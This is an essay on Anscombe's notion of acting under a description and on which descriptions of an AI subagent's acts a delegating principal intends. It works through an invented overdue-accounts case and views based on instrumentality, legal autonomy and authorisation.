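# Which descriptions of a delegated act does the principal intend? Action under a description and AI subagents

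## One act with many descriptions

In the philosophy of action, an act is intentional *under a description*. If someone saws a plank that belongs to a neighbour called Smith, "sawing a plank" and "sawing Smith's plank" are both true descriptions of the act. The person may intend the act under the first description without knowing that the second applies. The British philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe (1919–2001) gave the idea its modern form in *Intention* (1957), still a standard reference in the field.

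The idea of an act under a description matters when a task is delegated. A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf someone else does a task. If the principal gives the task to an AI system, the system may divide it among several AI agents, and the principal will know only some of the true descriptions of what each agent does. Which of those descriptions does the principal intend? And can dividing the task remove the descriptions under which somebody would have recognised a harm? Philosophy and law suggest three answers to the first question, all of which rely on the idea of an act under a description. They appeal to what the principal causes, authorises and plans, respectively.

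### The plank and the pump

Anscombe introduces the notion in section 6 of the book with a man who is sawing a plank. The plank is oak and belongs to Smith, the saw squeaks, and sawdust is piling up. So he is also sawing oak, sawing Smith's property, making a noise and making a mess, and he may know that he is doing some of these things but not others. Anscombe distinguishes failing to notice the squeak, which goes on alongside the sawing, from not knowing that the plank is Smith's. In a passage that the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention* reprints for students, Anscombe's point is that sawing Smith's plank is not a second thing the man does after sawing a plank. He lacks a fact about who owns the plank, which he could not learn by watching his hands.

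Anscombe finds out which descriptions an agent intends by asking him "Why are you doing that?", in the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) distinguishes this sense of "why" from others with everyday examples. If I tell you that the cafeteria has french fries today and you ask why, I may give you evidence, such as a sign that said so. If you ask why the lights went out, I give a cause, such as a blown fuse. If you ask why a man suddenly left a lecture, you are probably using "why" in Anscombe's sense, and I give his reason, such as that he needed more coffee.

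The man with the saw can reject the question by saying that he was not aware he was doing that. If he says this about sawing Smith's plank and it is true, he is not sawing Smith's plank intentionally, though he may be lying. For some descriptions the reply hardly makes sense. If he says he did not know he was sawing a plank at all, we start to wonder whether he knows the word "plank". If he instead answers "No reason", he accepts the question but has no reason to give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* lists this answer among those that show an act to be intentional.

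This test fails in some cases. The American philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies. He may be making all ten intentionally without knowing whether the tenth is coming through. Speaks accepts a weaker principle, on which anyone who acts intentionally is doing at least *one* thing that they believe they are doing. That seems right, but as Speaks points out, it can't separate the intended descriptions from the rest. The problem is a large one for delegation, since a principal rarely knows, while a task is under way, that it is succeeding. A principal who hopes that a description will come true can still intend it while unsure whether it has. The man with Smith's plank is in a different position, because he has no idea that the description might apply.

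In Anscombe's second example, in section 23, a man is pumping water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has poisoned the source with a slow poison whose effects go unnoticed until they can no longer be cured. The people in the house lead a powerful state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has worked out that better men will probably take over if they die. He has told the man at the pump all of this. Any true description of what the man is doing answers the question "What is he doing?" Aucouturier (2022) repeats some of Anscombe's descriptions in *Human action*: he is earning wages, supporting a family, wearing away the soles of his shoes, sweating. His arm is also casting a strange shadow on a rockery, and the pump is clicking out a rhythm.

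Asking "Why?" repeatedly puts some of these descriptions in order. The man moves his arm up and down to operate the pump, operates the pump to replenish the water supply, and replenishes the water supply to poison the inhabitants. Anscombe calls this an "A–D order", after its four descriptions. Each description after the first gives his intention in doing what the previous one describes, and the last gives an intention in doing what any of the earlier ones describes. The shadow and the clicking are not in the series, because he would say that he had not noticed them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasizes that he moves his arm *because* he is pumping, which is more than doing both at once. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the chain can often continue into the future, and that "to bring good men to power" is a good reason for poisoning bad ones even though nobody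 has yet come to power.

Which descriptions belong in the series depends on the man, and in section 25 Anscombe changes the example. Now he knows about the poison but says that he did not care about it and was only doing his job of pumping. His answer gives no reason for poisoning anyone, so by Anscombe's test he poisons the household knowingly but not intentionally. This result is uncomfortable, and Anscombe immediately asks whether people can settle what their intentions are by saying so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she treated that idea as absurd in her later writing on war. A bomber who kills civilians as the means of ending a war intends to kill them, whatever he tells himself. The result also does not clear the pumper of blame. Speaks observes that we may hold people responsible for effects that they did not intend but should have known about.

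A case of delegation lay behind Anscombe's *Intention*. In 1956 she publicly opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as US president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Rachael Wiseman reads the book as a product of this and similar quarrels. One defence of Truman was that he had killed nobody and had merely signed a piece of paper. He did sign a piece of paper, but the defence works only if that is the only description of what he did that matters.

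### What the phrase attaches to

Anscombe thought nobody could misunderstand the phrase "under a description" until, by her own account, later discussion showed her otherwise. In *Under a Description*, Anscombe (1979) answers the misunderstandings one at a time, and two of her replies matter for delegation.

Suppose I put a book down on a table, and there is a puddle of ink where I put it. My action was intentional under the description "putting the book down on the table" and unintentional under the description "putting the book down on a puddle of ink". The grammatical subject of that sentence is "my action", and "under the description" belongs to the predicate, which is what we assert about the action. Readers who attach the phrase to the subject end up with an extra entity, an action-under-a-description, and then worry about what sort of thing it could be. Anscombe compares the phrase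 with "qua" or "as". One person may draw one salary from a college as a teacher and another as a warden without being two employees. An act can likewise be both intentional and unintentional without contradiction, just as Socrates can be taller than Theaetetus and not taller than Plato.

Anscombe also replied to writers who spoke of an act as "done under" one description and not under another, which she found mystifying. "What happens happens under every description that is true of it!" The man with the saw really does saw Smith's plank. But somebody may know the act, want it or be able to explain it under one description and not under another. So we can ask whether anyone intended an act under a description only if that description is true of the act. People who have a reason for something they have not yet done must suppose that the description they have in mind will be true of it, and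 they can be wrong. If a manager orders letters to collect money that customers owe, one letter might go to a customer who owes nothing. "Asking for money that the customer owes" is false of that letter, so the letter does not fulfil the manager's intention. We can still ask whether the manager intended the letter under descriptions that are true of it, such as "asking an innocent customer for money".

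Someone can intend an act under one description and not another without thinking about descriptions at all. Anscombe imagines a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed, not knowing that a trapper has smeared the twig with sticky lime. The bird meant to land on the twig but not on the lime, though it landed only once. Birds have no language, so this difference can't depend on the bird putting its intention into words. Likewise, we can say what a principal wanted without supposing that he or she ever put it into a sentence.

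### The accordion, and how many acts there are

Many of the descriptions that are true of an act come from its effects. In *Agency*, Davidson (1971) describes a man who moves his finger and flicks a switch. This turns on the light, which lights up the room and alerts a prowler outside. We can say that the man did all of these things, including alerting the prowler. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg had named this the *accordion effect*, because we can stretch our description of what someone did to include more of the consequences, or squeeze it back to the movement of the finger. Davidson's formula is that "an agent causes what his actions cause".

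The man need not know that the prowler exists. His intentions beyond moving his finger are irrelevant to the inference, and Davidson says that the accordion effect will not show in what respect an act is intentional. But some intention has to be present at the start. A naval officer has sunk the *Bismarck* if he presses a button to call for tea and so fires the torpedo that sinks it, but not if a wave throws him against the button. Davidson holds that every action is intentional under some description. Aucouturier denies that Anscombe held that view, and quotes a later paper in which Anscombe says that "human action" covers more than intentional human action. Davidson also notes, in a footnote, that the inference becomes doubtful when the effect passes through a second agent who acts intentionally.

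An act can be described by its circumstances as well as its consequences. In another essay, *Freedom to Act*, Davidson puts a coin on the counter of a Paris newsstand and finds that it was a Greek drachma, which provokes some interesting language from the seller. "Provoking some interesting language" describes his act by its effect, but "putting down a drachma" is true because of what the coin was, and would be true even if the seller had said nothing. Smith's plank is like the drachma in this respect.

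Anscombe and Davidson hold that the man at the switch did only one thing. Davidson gives the example of a queen who kills a king by pouring poison into his ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do, and it "only remains for the poison to do its" work. Her killing the king is therefore the same act as her moving her hand, described by its result. Alvin Goldman, in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970), counts many acts. If John moves his hand, and by doing so frightens away a fly and moves his queen in a game of chess, Goldman counts each of these as a different act. He would even count saying "Hello" and saying it loudly as two acts.

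Anscombe thought most of Goldman's arguments frivolous, with one exception. John pulls a trigger, the gun goes off, and Jim dies. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to go off, so if pulling the trigger *was* killing Jim, we should be able to say that John's killing Jim caused the gun to go off, which sounds bizarre. Anscombe answers that "killing Jim" describes the act in the light of something that had not yet happened. "The widow stuck a knife into her husband" does the same, and nobody finds it paradoxical. The oddity disappears if we say "the act that turned out to be the killing of Jim caused the gun to go off". I find this convincing as a defence of counting one act, but it gives Goldman no reason to stop counting many, and Anscombe herself suspected that she and Goldman were talking about different things.

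We don't need to settle this dispute to answer questions about intention. Where Anscombe asks under which descriptions John intended his act, Goldman can ask which acts John intended. Each of Anscombe's descriptions corresponds to one of Goldman's acts, and on both views "moving the queen" is intended and "frightening away a fly" is not. Speaking of one act is shorter, and it helps us remember that someone who learns that the plank was Smith's has learned something about the sawing they already knew of.

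### The overdue accounts

In many current AI systems, several agents work on one task. Commonly, an AI agent called the *orchestrator* receives the principal's request, divides it into parts and instructs a *subagent* to do each part. This division is called *decomposition*, and a subagent may divide its own part again. Each subagent is typically a language model that starts afresh and works only from the orchestrator's instructions and whatever its tools return, such as the contents of a file or the result of a database search. It doesn't have the principal's original words, or what the other subagents have read, unless the orchestrator passes them on. When a subagent finishes, it returns a result, often a brief one, which the orchestrator uses in instructing the next. The subagents may all be copies of a single model that differ only in the text they work from.

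Here is an invented case. The credit manager of a firm tells such a system to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100, and says nothing about how. The orchestrator settles on a written demand for payment to 400 customers, on the estimate that one in four will pay. It gives the work to three subagents:

- The first lists the overdue accounts. Its instructions mention that a payment demand will follow. The ledger it reads has a column of notes, and the notes record that sixty of the 400 customers dispute the debt. The orchestrator asked for names, addresses and amounts, so the list leaves the notes out.
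- The second writes the demand. To get the tone right it reads the firm's customer charter, in which the firm promises not to pursue a debt while the customer disputes it. It never sees the list.
- The third receives the list and the letter, and sends the letter to all 400.

The manager knows about the promise but has not looked at the ledger and does not know that any of these customers has raised a dispute.

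The table gives some true descriptions of the third subagent's act of sending. A subagent "knows" something here only in the sense that the information is in the text it works from. The example doesn't depend on whether such systems have beliefs in any richer sense.

| True description of the sending | Who knows it |
|---|---|
| Passing 400 messages to the mail server | The third subagent, and the orchestrator from its report |
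| Sending 400 customers a demand for payment | The third subagent and the orchestrator; the manager does not yet know that the system chose letters |
| Trying to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100 | The orchestrator; the manager knows this much about whatever the system is doing |
| Asking sixty customers to pay debts that they dispute | The first subagent could have predicted it from the ledger and its instructions; nobody else has the facts |
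| Breaking the firm's promise to those sixty customers | Nobody: the first subagent has the disputes without the promise, and the manager and the second subagent have the promise without the disputes |
| Alarming some of the sixty | Those customers, once they open the letter |
| Adding 400 lines to the mail server's log | Nobody has looked |

"Breaking the firm's promise" is a *harm description*, a true description under which a competent observer would see that the act does harm. It is more like "sawing Smith's plank" than "alerting the prowler". A letter demanding a disputed debt breaks the promise as soon as it goes out, whether or not the customer minds, because the firm had already made the promise and the debt was already in dispute. "Alarming the customer" is true only if the letter has that effect, so it relies on the accordion effect, in which an act is redescribed to include its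 consequences.

The sending is complicated by having parts, since there are 400 letters and most of them break no promise. But the harm is still not a separate act added to the others. Anscombe allows that we may count an administration of poison as one action even if a fit of coughing interrupts it, and we can likewise count the mailing as one sending. The point about the plank also applies exactly to a single letter sent to a customer with a dispute. Demanding payment from that customer *is* breaking the promise, and an observer who watched the letter leave would see nothing extra happen.

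"Cutting the number of overdue accounts by 100" is not in the table because it is not yet true of sending the letters when they go out. It will become true if a hundred customers pay, just as "killing Jim" became true of pulling the trigger. The manager clearly intends it even before it becomes true.

Anscombe's question "Why?" can also be asked about sending the messages. The messages are passed to the server to send customers a demand for payment, the demand is meant to get overdue accounts off the books, and the manager wants a hundred fewer of those accounts. These descriptions form an order much as they did in the pump example, except that no one party can give all the answers. The third subagent's instructions supply the first answer, the orchestrator's supply the second, and only the manager could say what the reduction is for. If asked "Why are you breaking your promise to sixty customers?",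 the manager could honestly reply, "I didn't know I was doing that," as the man with the saw did when asked about Smith's plank.

A description of a subagent's act *carries over* when the principal intends the act under that description. A description can be true, and a court or an angry customer can attribute the act to the firm, without the description carrying over. "Trying to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100" carries over if any description does. "Sending 400 customers a demand for payment" is less clear, even if the manager's written mandate to the system allowed it, because the manager chose the goal and left the means to the orchestrator. Anscombe describes a similar case, in which a man directs a building project purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports. If all goes well, he knows what the builders are doing because they are doing what he ordered.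 But he orders every little thing that anyone does, whereas the credit manager gave a single order that did not mention letters.

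## The view that a subagent is the principal's instrument

On the simplest account of what a principal intends, subagents are tools. When someone breaks a window with a bat, the only intentions involved are that person's. If the three subagents in the case of the overdue accounts are also tools, the credit manager wrote to 400 customers using them, and we only need to ask under which true descriptions the manager intended to do so.

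### Why a subagent might be a tool

The argument begins with the accordion effect, the principle that agents cause whatever their actions cause. The manager's typed request led the orchestrator to write three sets of instructions, which led to a list, a letter and 400 messages. So by typing the request, the manager demanded payment from 400 customers and broke the firm's promise to sixty of them. With three hundred subagents the chain would be longer, but the manager would have done the same things. That should reassure anyone who worries that principals could stop misdeeds from counting as theirs by dividing up the work.

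Davidson gives a reason to think that a tool can't interrupt the chain between an agent and the results of his action. If a man swings a bat that hits a ball that breaks a window, he has hit the ball and broken the window. We don't say that the bat broke the window, although its movement helped to cause the breakage. The accordion effect applies only to agents, so we attribute the breakage to the man. If a subagent is like the bat, we should attribute the results of its activity to the manager.

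A tool can also produce a result that its user did not want. In another version of Davidson's naval example, the officer aims at a ship he takes to be the *Tirpitz* and sinks the *Bismarck*. Sinking the *Bismarck* is something he did, but not something he intended. On the instrument view, then, a principal can break a promise without meaning to. Anscombe's question "Why?" identifies what the manager did intend, because the answers lead from the typing to the hundred fewer overdue accounts and never include the broken promise.

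"Sending 400 customers a demand for payment" is harder for the view to handle, because the manager doesn't yet know about the letters. A defender can borrow Davidson's point about muscles. A man who raises his arm may not know which muscles he is contracting, but he intends to do with his body whatever will make the arm go up, and he knows that he is doing that. So he contracts the muscles intentionally under that description. Perhaps the manager likewise intended the letters under the description "whatever it takes to cut the number by 100".

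The comparison is clever, but it would make too much count as intended. There is more or less one way to raise an arm, and the man doesn't care which muscles it involves, whereas there are many ways to cut the number of overdue accounts. The orchestrator could have telephoned the customers, offered to let them pay in instalments, or written off a hundred debts. The write-off would have met the target overnight but horrified the manager. If "whatever it takes" is enough to make the manager intend the letters, it would also have been enough to make the manager intend the write-off. So the instrument view gives a firm answer about what the manager did, but a much less certain one about how much of it the manager intended.

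### Jones, Smith and Clifford

In a footnote to *Agency*, Davidson considers how the accordion effect applies when a second person's action intervenes. Jones intentionally causes Smith to intentionally shoot Clifford dead. "We certainly won't conclude that Jones shot Clifford," Davidson writes, and we may or may not say that Jones killed him. Yet Jones's action caused Smith's, and Smith's caused the death. If causation is transitive, so that whatever causes a cause also causes its effect, then Jones's action caused Clifford's death, and by Davidson's formula Jones caused it. Davidson mentions that someone could deny this by saying that transitivity fails in such cases, but he doesn't adopt that option.

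Without such a stopping place, the accordion would stretch absurdly far. A history teacher whose lessons inspire a pupil to stand for parliament has not stood for parliament, and an employer has not written every email that the staff write. We normally treat other people's responses to what we do as their own acts. If a subagent is more like Smith than like a bat, the manager's accordion stops at the request. Demanding payment is then something the subagent does, and descriptions of the demands are true of its act, not the manager's.

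In Anglo-American criminal law, a similar idea is a rule known as the *autonomy doctrine*, which the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré discuss in *Causation in the Law*. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues against the doctrine and quotes the lawyer Glanville Williams's statement of it. According to Williams, someone who starts a dangerous or criminal plan is often responsible for what happens if nobody else intervenes. But a later actor is responsible instead if he is old enough to be responsible, is of sound mind, has full knowledge of what he is doing, and isn't under pressure that the first person created. The later act then breaks "the moral connection" between what the first person did and the result.

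Because of the condition about knowledge, a nurse who gives an injection without knowing that a murderer has filled the syringe with poison does not take the murderer's place as the person responsible for the death. In our case, the subagent that sent the letters did not know that any customer disputed a debt. Even if it were a free adult of sound mind, it would not have fully known what it was doing when it broke the promise.

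Davidson's choice of verb also matters. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between two versions of the effect. Davidson's version applies to any effect of an action, while Feinberg's requires a specific verb that includes the effect, as "kill" includes death. Such a verb may not fit when the effect comes about through another person's action. For example, causing someone to move his finger is not moving his finger. "Shoot" is similarly restrictive, since whoever shoots has to fire the gun, but "send" allows delegation. A manager who asks a clerk to post a letter has sent a letter. So even if the subagent is an agent in its own right, it may still be true that the manager sent 400 demands, partly because of how English uses "send".

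Jones can also intend an act that he does not perform. In the example, he *intentionally* causes Smith to shoot Clifford, so he intends Smith's act under the description "shooting Clifford", although he shoots nobody himself. The footnote is a good objection to the claim that principals perform everything their agents do, but it does not settle what principals intend their agents to do.

### Two ways to have Mouzone killed

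Blomberg argues that a free intervening act need not break the moral connection, and compares two cases in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. The names come from the television series *The Wire*.

In *Lone Killer*, Stringer tracks Mouzone down, aims a handgun and pulls the trigger, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Mouzone will die. Mouzone dies. In *Testimony*, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, a notorious robber who thinks the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting that there is the same probability that Omar will decide to kill Mouzone and succeed. Omar could resist his desire for revenge, but he freely decides to act on it and shoots Mouzone dead. Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be liable for this.

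The argument that the two cases are morally alike goes as follows:

1. We directly control only our *basic actions*, such as making a decision or moving a finger. We are responsible for a basic action if we do it freely, know what we are doing, grasp its moral significance, are capable of moral feelings, and act on desires that nobody implanted in us by manipulation. We are also to blame for it if it is wrong and shows ill will or indifference.
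2. Responsibility passes from a basic action to an outcome if the action causes the outcome and the agent intended and foresaw that it would do so, in roughly the way that it did. Blame passes to the outcome on similar terms.
3. In *Lone Killer* the basic action is the movement of Stringer's finger. It caused Mouzone's death as Stringer intended and foresaw, so he is responsible and to blame for the killing.
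4. In *Testimony* the basic action is the movement of Stringer's tongue, lips and vocal cords. It also caused Mouzone's death as he intended and foresaw, by way of Omar's decision.
5. So Stringer is responsible and fully to blame for the killing in both cases.

Omar is fully to blame as well. Blomberg rejects the idea that Omar's blame reduces Stringer's. The argument assumes that people can be responsible for results that depend partly on luck, such as whether a bullet hits. Those who reject that assumption will stop at step 2, but they must also say that Stringer isn't responsible for Mouzone's death when Stringer shoots him himself.

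One objection is that nothing outside Omar can cause an act that is really up to him. Blomberg answers with a case in which Stringer poisons Mouzone's food and Omar has the antidote. It is up to Omar whether the poison kills, but if he does nothing, the poison still causes the death. Another objection is that a chain of causes running through a person is fragile. Omar might see a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. But someone who kills with an elaborate contraption, in which any of fifty parts could jam, is still responsible for the death. According to Blomberg, responsibility depends on whether the person at the start can foresee the result. A sturdy chain usually makes the result easier to foresee, and orders within a hierarchy tend to produce sturdy chains.

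Blomberg challenges the autonomy doctrine by asking us to imagine that Stringer had lied. In *Deception*, the beloved's death really was an accident, and Stringer frames Mouzone for it. Most of us would hold Stringer responsible for what follows. Yet he can predict Omar's reaction to the truth just as well as to the lie, so it is hard to see why telling the truth should free him of responsibility. Blomberg allows that the doctrine may be good legal policy, because courts can rarely find out what someone in Stringer's position foresaw. This seems right, but it makes the doctrine of little use for judging a principal whose intentions we already know.

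The argument does not show that Stringer killed Mouzone in *Testimony*. Blomberg says this explicitly, and says that whether Stringer did depends on the meaning of "kill". Ramón Mercader drove the ice axe into Trotsky's head, but plenty of people would say that Stalin killed Trotsky. The argument also does not show that Stringer intended Omar's act under every description. If Omar kills Mouzone with special brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, then Stringer intended the killing but not its brutality, and the brutality does not express his ill will.

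"Breaking the firm's promise" is like the brutality. The manager is responsible for any fall in overdue accounts, because the manager intended and foresaw it. The principle in step 2 doesn't make the manager responsible for the broken promise, which the manager neither intended nor foresaw. But the principle gives only a sufficient condition for responsibility, so failing to meet it doesn't clear the manager. Blomberg thinks people can also be responsible, though less than fully to blame, for wrongs they bring about through recklessness or negligence. The manager knew about the promise and could have asked whether any of the accounts were in dispute.

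Blomberg takes an example from a textbook account of German law. One man wants to kill an enemy. A second man points to a passer-by and falsely tells him that this is the enemy, and the first man shoots the passer-by. The first man didn't know that he was killing someone other than his enemy, but the second man intended him to do so. A German court can convict both as perpetrators of the same murder. So the person behind an act can intend it under a description that the intermediary doesn't know. A spiteful manager who knew about the disputes and wanted to break the promise could have used the same three subagents, and "breaking the promise" would then carry over even though none of the subagents knew of it.

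### Whether a subagent means to do anything

Is an AI subagent more like the gun or like Omar? In Davidson's footnote, Smith counts as a second agent as long as he acts intentionally. The autonomy doctrine also requires the later actor to be free, responsible and fully informed. A subagent might therefore count as a second agent by Davidson's standard but not under the autonomy doctrine.

Anscombe's bird on the limed twig passes the easier test, though it has no language. Anscombe says we can leave open whether the bird also *believes* anything, for instance that landing on the twig is a way to get at the seed. If that is right, a subagent doesn't need a human mind to send letters intentionally. It also doesn't need to say that it intends to, and saying so would prove little. We would want to know whether it aims to get the letters out, as the bird aims to land on the twig.

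This is fairly easy to tell with the bird. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why it is harder with a language model. We can be fairly sure what animals are after, since food, safety, fighting and mating cover most situations, so we can infer their beliefs from their behaviour. With language models we are often unsure about both the aims and the beliefs, and many combinations of the two would fit the same behaviour. A subagent's instructions do state an aim, but the dispute is about whether the subagent is pursuing that aim or only producing text that such an instruction would usually lead to.

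Philosophers who take artificial intentions seriously point to how AI agents are built and what they can do. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes "language agents", in which a language model works with files that record the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. In one such system, a simulated town called Smallville, each character uses the model to plan its day in detail from its memories of the day before, and then revises the plan. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, add the example of coding agents, which break a large objective into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests, and try something else when a plan fails. They often write out a plan as bullet points and then follow it. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is complex enough and they best explain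 it. It is natural to explain a coding agent's behaviour in this way.

Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave the question open, for several reasons:

- An agent's goals come from a user's prompt.
- Each session starts from a blank slate, so the agent builds up no lasting set of beliefs.
- The training that shapes a model's conduct may produce only shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, as the philosopher Raphaël Millière has argued.
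- A slightly different question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see one goal behind it all. They think this is potentially the most serious problem.

Not all of these matter for a single act of sending. Clerks also get their goals from other people, but they post letters intentionally. The bird's aim may last only a few seconds. Instability is more troubling, because if rewording the instruction without changing its meaning would have led the subagent to do something quite different, we have less reason to think that it was aiming at anything. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest in reply that each session may be a separate agent with its own goals, or that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour. The first reply suits subagents well, since a subagent often exists for only one task.

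Other philosophers deny that more capable behaviour would settle the matter. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model's intentionality is derived, not intrinsic. "Intentionality" here means being *about* something. A map is about a city only because people made it and use it that way, whereas a person's thoughts are about the city without anyone using them that way. For Keshet, responsibility requires intrinsic intentionality, and with it an agent that can make commitments and regard its actions as its own. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns against confusing intentionality in this sense with acting intentionally. Even if a model's words really are about the world, it doesn't follow that the model does anything intentionally. The overview also finds no strong evidence that current systems have the kinds of agency people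 ascribe to them.

Keshet's view leaves a gap, although it appears to support the instrument view. If a subagent's aims are derived, we should be able to say from whom. The instruction to send the letters came from the orchestrator, whose own aims would also be derived, and the manager never thought of letters. We can trace the aim of cutting the overdue accounts to a person, but not the choice of letters.

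Some work takes an intermediate position. The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Intention-like representations in language models?*, compares two kinds of internal representation in language models with five properties that philosophers have associated with intentions. He finds many similarities and some important differences. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, focus more on people who work with a model. They call the resulting agency "midtended" and place it closer to a person's own intentional agency than the use of any earlier technology was.

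Researchers also disagree about where to look for evidence of intention. Ward and colleagues (2024) define the intention with which a system acts in terms of its reasons for choosing as it does, and show how to infer this from its behaviour. A similar test might be to tell our subagent that the mail server is down and see whether it looks for another way to send the letters. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that looking inside a model for something that resembles an intention is too fragile a method on its own. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is still little evidence about how memory, tools and the ability to act, which set a subagent apart from a chatbot, affect such questions.

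This evidence supports, at most, attributing something like the bird's intention to our subagent. It may have meant to send the letters, but it certainly did not mean to break a promise, because the text it worked from contained neither the promise nor the disputes. Nothing here suggests that it was the free and fully informed actor that the autonomy doctrine describes. An intention this limited may not be enough to stop the accordion effect. We say that a shepherd has penned the sheep even though the sheepdog, as far as anyone can tell, turned the flock on purpose.

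### What carries over on each answer

Suppose first that subagents are tools. Then every description in the chain is true of what the manager did, including "demanding payment from 400 customers" and "breaking the firm's promise to sixty of them". The manager intended the act as "trying to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100", having given the instruction for that purpose, but did not intend it as "breaking the promise", for the same reason that the officer did not intend to sink the *Bismarck*. Both descriptions belong to the same causal chain, so we can distinguish the intended one only by asking the manager "Why?"

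If the subagents have intentions of their own, they may have done things that the manager did not do, depending on the verb. The manager can still intend their acts, as Jones intended Smith's, and the same descriptions carry over. But a subagent may now also intend its act under descriptions that the manager never considered. An agent's intentions do not thereby become the principal's, just as Omar's brutality does not become Stringer's. For example, if a subagent had learned of the promise and sent the letters in order to break it, "breaking the promise" would be an intended description of the sending, but the intention would be the subagent's and not the manager's.

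Whether a subagent is a tool therefore matters a good deal for who did what, but hardly at all for what the principal intended. It also doesn't help with the description that gave trouble at the start, because in either case the manager caused the letters without having thought of them. The manager would presumably not have minded that the system sent letters, but would have objected if it had written off a hundred debts, although both are ways of doing what the manager asked. A written mandate that permitted letters and ruled out write-offs would distinguish the two, whether or not the subagent was a tool.

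## The view that the principal's authorisation decides

On the authorisation view, a description of a subagent's act carries over to the principal if and only if the principal authorised an act of that description. If a manager's mandate permits letters and rules out write-offs, the manager has authorised only the letters, so a description of the subagent's act as a write-off doesn't carry over.

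The view is attractive because it doesn't require us to know whether a subagent has intentions of its own, and because an authorisation often leaves a record that other people can check. Lawyers have also spent centuries working out what it means to authorise someone, and engineers have begun to write similar rules into software.

### Acting through a spokesperson

When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced something. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, analyses cases like this, in which one person's or group's act counts as something another has done. In the simplest case, the members of a group agree on a spokesperson and give her a message. The group has to authorise both the person and the message. The audience also has to recognise that she is speaking in her role, so the group doesn't announce anything if she tells a neighbour the same thing in a private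 conversation.

Ludwig compares her statement to a banknote or the king in a game of chess. A piece of wood is the king only because both players accept it as such, and her words are the group's announcement only because the group and its audience accept them as such. So by authorising her, the group helps to make her words an announcement, in addition to causing the announcement as someone might cause a window to break.

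A comparison with guardians shows how much authorisation matters. If I give someone a power of attorney and she sells my house, I have sold my house. If a court-appointed guardian sells a child's house in the child's name, the house also changes hands, but we don't say that the child sold it, because the child didn't authorise anyone.

Proxies can also have the authority to appoint further proxies, as when a legislature hands work to its committees. The manager, the orchestrator and the subagents form a chain of this kind. Ludwig points out that the same verb may not apply to everyone in the chain. Citizens don't vote on a bill when their representatives do, and when the Senate ratifies a treaty, the United States enters into it. This is like the earlier difference between "send", which allows delegation, and "shoot", which does not.

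The legal scholar Leow (2019), in *Understanding Agency*, defines legal agency as the ability to use one or more of the principal's legal powers. Normally only the owner of a house can transfer it, so an agent who can do so is using the owner's power. A sheepdog has no such power, however useful it is to the shepherd. Leow gives three grounds on which someone may have this "proxy power". The principal may have shown a wish to confer it, the principal's interests may urgently need protection, or the principal may be a company, which can express its will only through an agent. Urgent need explains how the master of a ship in distress can make a salvage contract that binds the shipowner. The owner may not know that the ship is in distress, so we can't infer what a person intends from someone else's power to act for them alone.

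### The limits of a proxy's power

In *Proxy Responsibility*, Garcia-Godinez (2026) divides a proxy's action into two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution. The principal is the author of the action only if the execution stays within the proxy power. Principals also can't confer powers they lack, so I can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house I don't own.

Some descriptions of a delegated act may fit the principal, while others fit only the proxy. In Garcia-Godinez's example, a company authorises its spokesperson to announce a new policy without specifying the words, and she uses derogatory language. The company announced a new policy, but we may not be able to attribute her words to the company. Garcia-Godinez follows Davidson in holding that an action is intentional only under a description that reflects the agent's reasons. The principal and the proxy both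 intend the authorised action, but the principal may not intend the specific way the proxy carries it out. This position comes close to the authorisation view.

If the firm's promise means that the manager may not demand disputed debts, the manager can't authorise anyone else to do so. Sixty of the letters then fall outside the proxy power, and Garcia-Godinez would treat the proxy as their author. A human proxy who exceeds the power may have to compensate the principal, but a subagent has no money to do so.

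A more basic difficulty is that, according to Garcia-Godinez, a proxy must be an autonomous agent that accepts its role, which is why a dog can't be its owner's proxy. A subagent that has intentions only in the sense that Anscombe's bird does would fail this condition too. If authorisation is to decide which descriptions carry over, a principal must be able to give it without the recipient accepting it.

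### What an agent may do without being told

People who delegate a job can't list every step, and the law doesn't require them to. The Restatement (Third) of Agency (American Law Institute, 2006) summarises common-law rules that US courts often follow. Under section 2.02, an agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's words and objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning applies. Otherwise the agent should understand it as a reasonable person in the same position would, given the context and the agent's duty to the principal.

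Suppose a manager tells a human clerk to cut the number of overdue accounts by 100. Writing to customers is an ordinary way to do this, and buying stamps is incidental to it. Writing off 100 debts would also cut the number by 100, but no reasonable clerk would think the manager wanted that, so the clerk has no authority to do it. The rule therefore avoids the problem with "whatever it takes", which covered the write-offs as well as the letters.

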